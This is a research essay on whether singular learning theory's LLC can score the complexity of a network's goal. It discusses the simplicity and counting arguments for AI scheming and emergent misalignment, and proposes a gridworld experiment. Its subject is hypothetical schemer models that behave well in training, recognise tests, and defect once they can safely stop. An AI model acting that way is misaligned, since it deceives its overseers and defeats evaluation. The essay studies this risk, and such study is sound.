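A model trained on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or become harmful more generally. If both solutions fit the training data, their relative complexity might help explain which one the model learns. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues that found the general solution much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Their work compared two changes to the same trained model, so it does not show that general misalignment would be simpler to learn from scratch.

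Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. They wanted a run with both lower training loss and better alignment than another run. The largest such difference was small, and it shrank as they evaluated more answers. This fits the idea that narrow solutions are hard to reach, but all the runs used LoRA and may have ended at the same kind of solution.

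Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiments show that training can find narrow solutions. When they trained all the weights at a low learning rate, the model fitted the training data about as well as the LoRA models did, yet gave few misaligned answers. Which solution is easier to find therefore depends on the training method as well as on the two solutions.

Measurements of how easily the change can be reversed are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. Much of this effect came from a difference in response length in the training data. After evening out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the researchers no longer saw the rapid recovery, and they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles.

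## Whether such a score could be given to a network's goal

The experiments on policies and fine-tuned models did not score a goal on its own, so the definitions are the main basis for judging whether that is possible.

### The simplicity argument compares whole networks

Suppose training could end at either of two networks with the same loss, one a schemer and the other not. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples favours the schemer by a factor of about

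n^(LLC of the non-schemer − LLC of the schemer)

After a million examples, a difference of 1/2 between the two LLCs makes the schemer a thousand times as probable. Both LLCs describe whole networks, so comparing them doesn't require finding the goal inside either network. Barez and colleagues note that the LLC can distinguish models trained under different settings even when their training losses are similar, which is the kind of comparison the argument relies on.

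The factor is approximate. The learner's prior also adds a constant to the free energy. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, this constant can matter when n is small, and a different prior can delay or prevent a switch between solutions.

The number of solutions matters too. If a thousand separate scheming solutions each had the same LLC, loss and prior weight as the non-scheming one, together they would be a thousand times as probable as it after any number of examples. This is one way to read the counting argument for scheming, according to which training is likely to produce a schemer because so many goals would motivate scheming. The non-scheming solution would offset that thousand-to-one advantage if its LLC were lower by 1/2 after a million examples, or by only 1/4 after a trillion.

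The goal circuitry is whatever weights make a network pursue one outcome and not another, and its score is a different quantity. If the other weights in two networks have the same score when the goal circuitry is frozen, the networks' LLCs differ by the difference between the marginal contributions of their goal circuitry. Scoring the goal circuitry with the other weights frozen is guaranteed to give the same difference only if the goal circuitry does not interact with those weights.

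The table shows three networks in which one weight, v, holds the goal and another, u, does everything else. Training brings both weights to 0, and u scores 1/2 in all three networks when v is frozen.

| Training loss | LLC of the whole | Frozen score of v | Marginal contribution of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| u² | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The goal has the same frozen score in the first two networks, yet after a million examples the learner's odds are a thousand to one in favour of the second over the first. The goal's frozen score differs between the second and third networks, but the learner's odds between them are even.

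"Everything else" is also unlikely to match in two networks trained separately. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has to work out why performing well serves its goals and when to stop, and that this reasoning might need its own parameters. Hubinger's toy analysis leaves out any such parameters by assuming that the two kinds of network differ only in their goals. A score for the goal alone would leave them out too.

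### How much a small difference would matter

Carlsmith doubts that goals differ much in complexity. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept would then take about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.

A schemer needs the concept of honesty anyway, so its real saving is smaller. A goal might require only a "pointer" that marks an existing concept as the one to pursue. If the model has 2^50 concepts, about 10^15, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to identify one. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal would save at most 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion of the model's parameters.

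That fraction is the right figure if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other work, which is the mechanism Carlsmith finds most convincing. A Bayesian learner instead responds to the absolute difference in LLC, which can decide the outcome even when the extra parameters are a negligible share of the network. If the loss constrained each of the 50 extra parameters quadratically, they would add 25 to the LLC, and after a million examples the odds would be 10^150 to one against the goal that needs them.

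By the same arithmetic, a tiny difference in loss can outweigh a difference in LLC. After a million examples, an LLC advantage of 25 lowers the free energy by about 345, which an extra loss of 0.00035 per example would cancel. After a trillion examples, an extra loss of 7 × 10^−10 per example would cancel the advantage. A schemer that occasionally made a mistake while considering its long-term plans could easily have a larger extra loss than that. The simplicity argument assumes that both kinds of network do equally well in training, and with this much data their losses would have to be almost identical.

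Carlsmith has another reason for doubt. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, regardless of the path it took through the possible networks, it should produce schemers with the simplest long-term goal, for which he uses "maximize hydrogen" as a stand-in. A model trained only to collect gold coins would then end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, which he finds hard to believe.

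### The training loss may not constrain the goal at all

Two goals can call for the same behaviour throughout training. Suppose an agent's output is

a + g·x

where x is 0 in situations where the two goals agree and 1 where they conflict. In training, x is always 0 and the correct output is 1. The training loss is then (a − 1)², and g can take any value. A network with g = 0 and a network with g = 1 act differently whenever the goals conflict, but g scores 0 in both.

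A different loss can give g a positive score. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a "behavioral loss", the average squared distance between the altered network's outputs and the original's. They introduced it partly because an ordinary loss can stay the same while the network's function changes, for example when the network's error grows on one input and shrinks on another. The LLC of the behavioral loss is therefore at least as high as that of the training loss.

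Bushnaq and colleagues define this loss on the training inputs, where g still has no effect. Applying it to inputs on which the goals conflict extends their proposal. Ji and colleagues set a precedent by measuring divergence from Pythia-1B's own predictions on bracket strings they chose.

Let u and v be the changes in a and g from their trained values. The scores depend on which inputs the loss covers.

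| Inputs | Loss | LLC of the whole | Frozen score of g | Marginal contribution of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals agree (x = 0) | u² | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Goals conflict (x = 1) | (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Half of each | ½u² + ½(u + v)² | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

On the inputs where the goals conflict, a change in *a* can cancel a change in *g*, so using only those inputs does not isolate the goal. Mixing in the training inputs prevents this cancellation. A researcher could then subtract each weight's frozen score on the training inputs from its frozen score on the mixture, which leaves 0 for *a* and 1/2 for *g*.

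In this network, g scores 1/2 whether its trained value is 0 or 1, so the two goals are equally complex. Other architectures can give them different scores. Suppose the output is a + c·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and in one network b₁, b₂ and c are all 0, so the output doesn't depend on x₁ or x₂. With a frozen, the loss on varied inputs behaves like c²(b₁² + b₂²), so the three weights together score 1/2. In a network where all three equal 1, the loss constrains two independent combinations of them, and they score 1. The goal that depends on more features has the higher score.

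However, this score may be unrelated to what training selects. The free energy formula concerns the training loss. If the training data never distinguish g = 0 from g = 1, the two networks lie in the same flat region of that loss, and the LLC gives no basis for choosing between them. The learner's belief about g then stays the same as its prior. A score computed on other inputs would measure how precisely the weights must be set for the network to keep pursuing its goal, but the theorem gives no reason to expect training to select networks with lower scores.

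Training can still favour one of two kinds of goal that produce the same behaviour, if they produce it by different means. A non-schemer's goal directly shapes what it does in training, so the loss constrains the weights that specify the goal. Almost any long-term goal would give a schemer the same reason to behave well in training. Changing the weights to specify another such goal would leave that behaviour the same, so the choice among those goals would add nothing to the schemer's LLC.

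Suppose the non-schemer needs ten constrained weights to specify its goal, the schemer needs m constrained weights for its extra reasoning, and nothing else differs. These weights add 5 to the non-schemer's score and m/2 to the schemer's, so the schemer is simpler if m is less than ten. On this account, the complexity of the schemer's particular goal does not affect the comparison.

A reader commenting on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes a similar point about strings of text. "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and whatever random content follows the shorter string becomes the goal. The commenter concludes that counting goals and comparing their simplicity are two versions of the same argument.

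To score a real schemer's goal, researchers would need inputs that lead it to act on that goal. If it recognizes those inputs as a test, it will behave as a non-schemer would, and the weights that specify its goal will again appear to be free.

### Finding the weights

We know which weights encode the goal in these examples, but in a real network a researcher would have to find them first, and any mistake in finding them would affect the score.

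One option is ablation. Ji and colleagues note that the result depends on what replaces the missing output and on how the researcher groups the components and measures the effect. Ablating one component at a time can also miss roles that several components share, as in Pythia-1B. Goals need an additional check, because an agent that no longer reaches the cheese after an ablation may have lost its ability to see the cheese or plan a route, rather than its goal. Better evidence would be a change after which the agent competently pursues something else.

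A researcher could use gradients, which take less compute, to find the weights whose small changes most affect the predictions where the goals conflict. This would miss weights that have no first-order effect. For example, in the network where b₁, b₂ and c are all 0, changing any one of them alone does nothing, although together they determine whether the network ignores x₁ and x₂.

A researcher could also fine-tune the network towards another goal and see which weights change. The update shows one way to redirect the network, but it may override the old goal without changing the weights that encode it. It may also only strengthen something the network had already learned, as seems to happen in emergent misalignment. If the component is defined as movement along a single update direction, its score can be at most 1/2, however complex the goal, because it has only one free parameter.

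Parameter decomposition does not require researchers to specify the behaviour in advance. Braun and colleagues point out that their method, unlike the data-refined LLC, searches for the subsets of the data on which particular directions in weight space do not matter. It might therefore reveal goal circuitry that researchers had not thought to look for, unless the goal is active on every input.

Errors in choosing the component could hide or reverse the difference between two goals' scores. Suppose the goals take 10 and 12 constrained weights, so they score 5 and 6 if the weights do not interact. If the chosen component also includes 90 constrained weights for recognizing objects, the scores become 50 and 51, and a 2% estimation error could hide the difference. If the researcher instead finds all the weights for the first goal but only half of those for the second, the scores become 5 and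 3, and the order reverses.

### Whether there is a separate goal to find

Carlsmith describes a spectrum of goal-directedness from "clean" to "messy", and places humans somewhere in the middle. At the clean end, the network divides into a goal and a general engine for pursuing goals. At the messy end, goal-directedness emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, with no clear line between goals, beliefs and abilities. He considers it a very open question how well the clean picture matches what happens inside neural networks.

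Belrose and Pope reject the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal. They contrast "goal realism", the view that an AI system's goal is a real object inside it that explains its behaviour, with "goal reductionism", the view that talk of goals is a way to classify patterns of behaviour. They argue that a separate goal slot would be inefficient because the network would have to keep information that is useful only for goals it does not have, and could not specialize in the one it does. They add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than building it from reusable parts.

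They also argue that an explicit inner objective might not determine what a system does. Their example is a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The planner would not blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, even though that would prevent lawsuits. If it could choose among enough plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating.

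The hospital planner raises a problem for complexity scores even if goal realism is true. Its classifier is an explicit objective, and a researcher could list the classifier's weights and score them. But the planner's behaviour depends just as much on which plans the language model generates, and the classifier's score would not measure that.

Carlsmith gives reasons to expect some separation. People can reason about how to do an unfamiliar task and often do a decent job on the first try. This suggests they have some reusable ability to pursue whatever goal they are given, and he expects AI systems that match humans on diverse tasks to need one too. An explicit goal can also explain a long series of actions that otherwise have little in common, which would be hard to explain with a list of habits.

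He also describes pressure in the other direction. Minds with limited resources often do better in a narrow range of situations by relying on heuristics. For example, a bond trader's rules of thumb may beat explicit reasoning about every trade. Values and abilities can then become mixed. He imagines an animal rights advocate who works on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. The advocate will probably do the job worse than someone who loves the work, because compassion affects both what the advocate wants and how well they handle the animals.

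Carlsmith thinks scheming may require a cleaner form of goal-directedness than ordinary good behaviour does, because a schemer's good behaviour has to depend on its calculating that behaving well leads to power. If so, researchers might find identifiable goal circuitry in a schemer but none in the non-schemer they want to compare it with.

Goal reductionism is less of a problem when comparing whole networks. The comparison requires two networks that behave differently when the goals conflict, but neither network has to have a goal stored inside it.

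Belrose and Pope also object to the simplicity argument directly. They write that neural networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. They parody the argument as well. A network that overfits could do something trivial outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer, so overfitting should be simpler than generalizing, yet networks usually generalize.

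One reply to the parody is that such a network would need to detect when an input lies outside its training set, which takes more than following one rule everywhere. A schemer also needs something extra, since it has to recognize when it can safely stop behaving well. If the weights for recognizing that moment have no effect during training, the training loss does not constrain them, so they add nothing to the LLC, but training also does nothing to give them useful values.

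### Whether the LLC measures the right kind of simplicity

Even a well-defined score for a goal would be of little use if the LLC were the wrong measure of simplicity. Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that nothing in the theory links a low LLC to a simple function. The link depends on which function the architecture assigns to each setting of the weights, and the theory's main results hold regardless of that assignment.

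Skalse's example is a learner with 15 weights that represents polynomials up to the fourth degree. The constant term is a single weight, while the coefficient of x⁴ is the product of five weights. Skalse argues that if the only training point is (1, 1), the learner will be biased towards x⁴ over the constant function 1, even though the constant function is the natural guess.

The example does not quite work, because a single data point constrains only one combination of the weights and every solution has an LLC of 1/2. A learner with one weight w makes the point better:

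f(x) = w + (1 − w)·x⁴ − w²·(1 − w)

This function is the constant 1 when w = 1 and x⁴ when w = 0, and both pass through (1, 1). The squared error at that point is w⁴(1 − w)². Near w = 1 it behaves like (1 − w)², which gives an LLC of 1/2, and near w = 0 it behaves like w⁴, which gives 1/4. After a million examples at (1, 1), a Bayesian learner favours x⁴ over the constant by a factor of about 32.

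Murfet, in the comments on Skalse's post, accepted that such cases are possible. He distinguished the LLC from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify the function from scratch, while the LLC measures the information needed to refine an almost correct setting of the weights in a particular network. Both agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular, among models with more parameters than they need, generalize so well. Skalse expects a low LLC to go with simplicity in neural networks, but regards this as an extra assumption.

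Skalse's own explanation is that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like random sampling from the weights that fit the data. This bias toward simple functions could matter more than the LLC when the training data never distinguish two goals. The LLC gives no reason to expect one over the other, but one of them might still occupy a much larger share of the weights that fit.

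Another objection concerns description length. *Simple versus Short* (2024) considers a learner that searches for a program's code, where the machine running the program may misread each symbol with some small probability. These error probabilities vary continuously, so the code has an LLC.

A symbol that the program uses contributes at most 1/2 to the LLC, and less if the program can recover from misreading it. Suppose the program gives a wrong answer only if it misreads a symbol twice. If each misreading has probability h, the chance of a wrong answer is proportional to h² instead of h. If the loss is the square of the change in the output probabilities, it then rises as h⁴ instead of h², and the symbol contributes 1/4. If these contributions add, a program with 150 such symbols has an LLC of 37.5 and counts as simpler than a program with 100 unprotected symbols, which has an LLC of 50.

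We don't know whether neural network training has a similar preference. *Simple versus Short* suggests that backup heads, which take over when other attention heads fail, may be an example. It also speculates that an agent that takes control of its environment could use a simpler policy because it could correct its errors as it goes, which might link simplicity to goal-directedness. If error correction does lower the LLC, a goal that a network stored redundantly would get a low score, even though a full description of the goal circuitry would be long.

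This is compatible with the link to description length in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. That link is about descriptions of the data, not the shortest program that would compute the same function.

Elliott and colleagues write that the LLC makes the notion of complexity rigorous in the Bayesian setting. No other measure of complexity could replace it in the formulas for the free energy and the expected prediction error. The case for the LLC therefore does not depend on its resemblance to program length.

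Carlsmith warns against making the preference for simplicity true by definition, and Belrose and Pope also criticize doing so. This defence avoids the problem because researchers can estimate the LLC from the shape of the loss around a solution, without knowing how often training finds it. The claim that gradient descent prefers solutions with a low LLC could therefore turn out to be false.

### An experiment that could test the idea

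Researchers could use small agents to test whether scores for goal circuitry predict which goals training produces. Suppose an agent moves around a grid containing a red object and a blue object. One goal is to reach the red object. Another is to reach the red object when starting in the left half of the grid and the blue object when starting in the right half. The second goal should be more complex because it has an extra condition.

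The researchers would first train many networks for each goal, using episodes in which only that goal earns the full reward. They would then compare networks that navigate equally well and have the same regret on episodes where the goals agree, which here are those that start in the left half. The grid is small enough to calculate regret exactly.

The researchers would next choose the goal circuitry using one set of inputs and score it on another, with divergence from the network's own behaviour as the loss. The inputs should include cases where the goals agree and cases where they conflict. To check that a difference in scores comes from the goal, the researchers would also score control sets with the same number of weights from the same layers. Ablating some of these sets should have about as much effect as ablating the goal circuitry, since a component's score may otherwise reflect only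 its importance. As another control, they would compare networks trained to reach the red object with networks trained to reach the blue one. These two goals are equally complex, so they should get equal scores.

Finally, the researchers would train new networks only on episodes where the goals agree, then see which goal each network pursues when the goals conflict. They should record their predictions before this step.

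For a Bayesian learner, the theory predicts how probability is divided between the two goals from the LLCs of the whole networks, computed on the episodes where the goals agree. If the LLCs differ by 0.2 and nothing else favours either goal, about 86% of the probability should be on the simpler goal after 10,000 episodes, and about 94% after a million. Gradient descent may not match these figures, but it should still arrive at the simpler goal more often than not. At 10,000 episodes, a regret difference of 0.0002 would cancel the simpler goal's advantage, which is why the losses have to match so closely.

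One pair of goals would not be enough to test the score. With 20 unrelated pairs, a score no better than chance would identify the more common goal in at least 15 of them only about 2% of the time.

The new networks' training must also never include situations where the goals conflict. A comment on Belrose and Pope's post describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent collects a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. If 2% of episodes distinguish the goals and the wrong goal loses half the reward in each, the difference in regret is 0.01. After 10,000 episodes, the wrong goal would need an LLC about 11 lower to offset that difference.

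If the LLCs of the whole networks predicted the outcome but the scores of the goal circuitry did not, the researchers might have chosen the wrong weights or ignored interactions with the rest of the network. If the control sets predicted the outcome just as well as the goal circuitry, the scores would reflect some general difference between the networks. If training consistently favoured one goal although the whole networks had the same LLC, Skalse's account might explain why. Researchers could check this by sampling random weights that fit the data and counting how many of the resulting networks pursue each goal.

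If the scores did predict which goal training selects, the next step would be to repeat the experiment with larger networks and less artificial tasks. The scores might predict the goal less well there, just as the correlation between component scores and ablation effects in Pythia-1B fell sharply on natural text.
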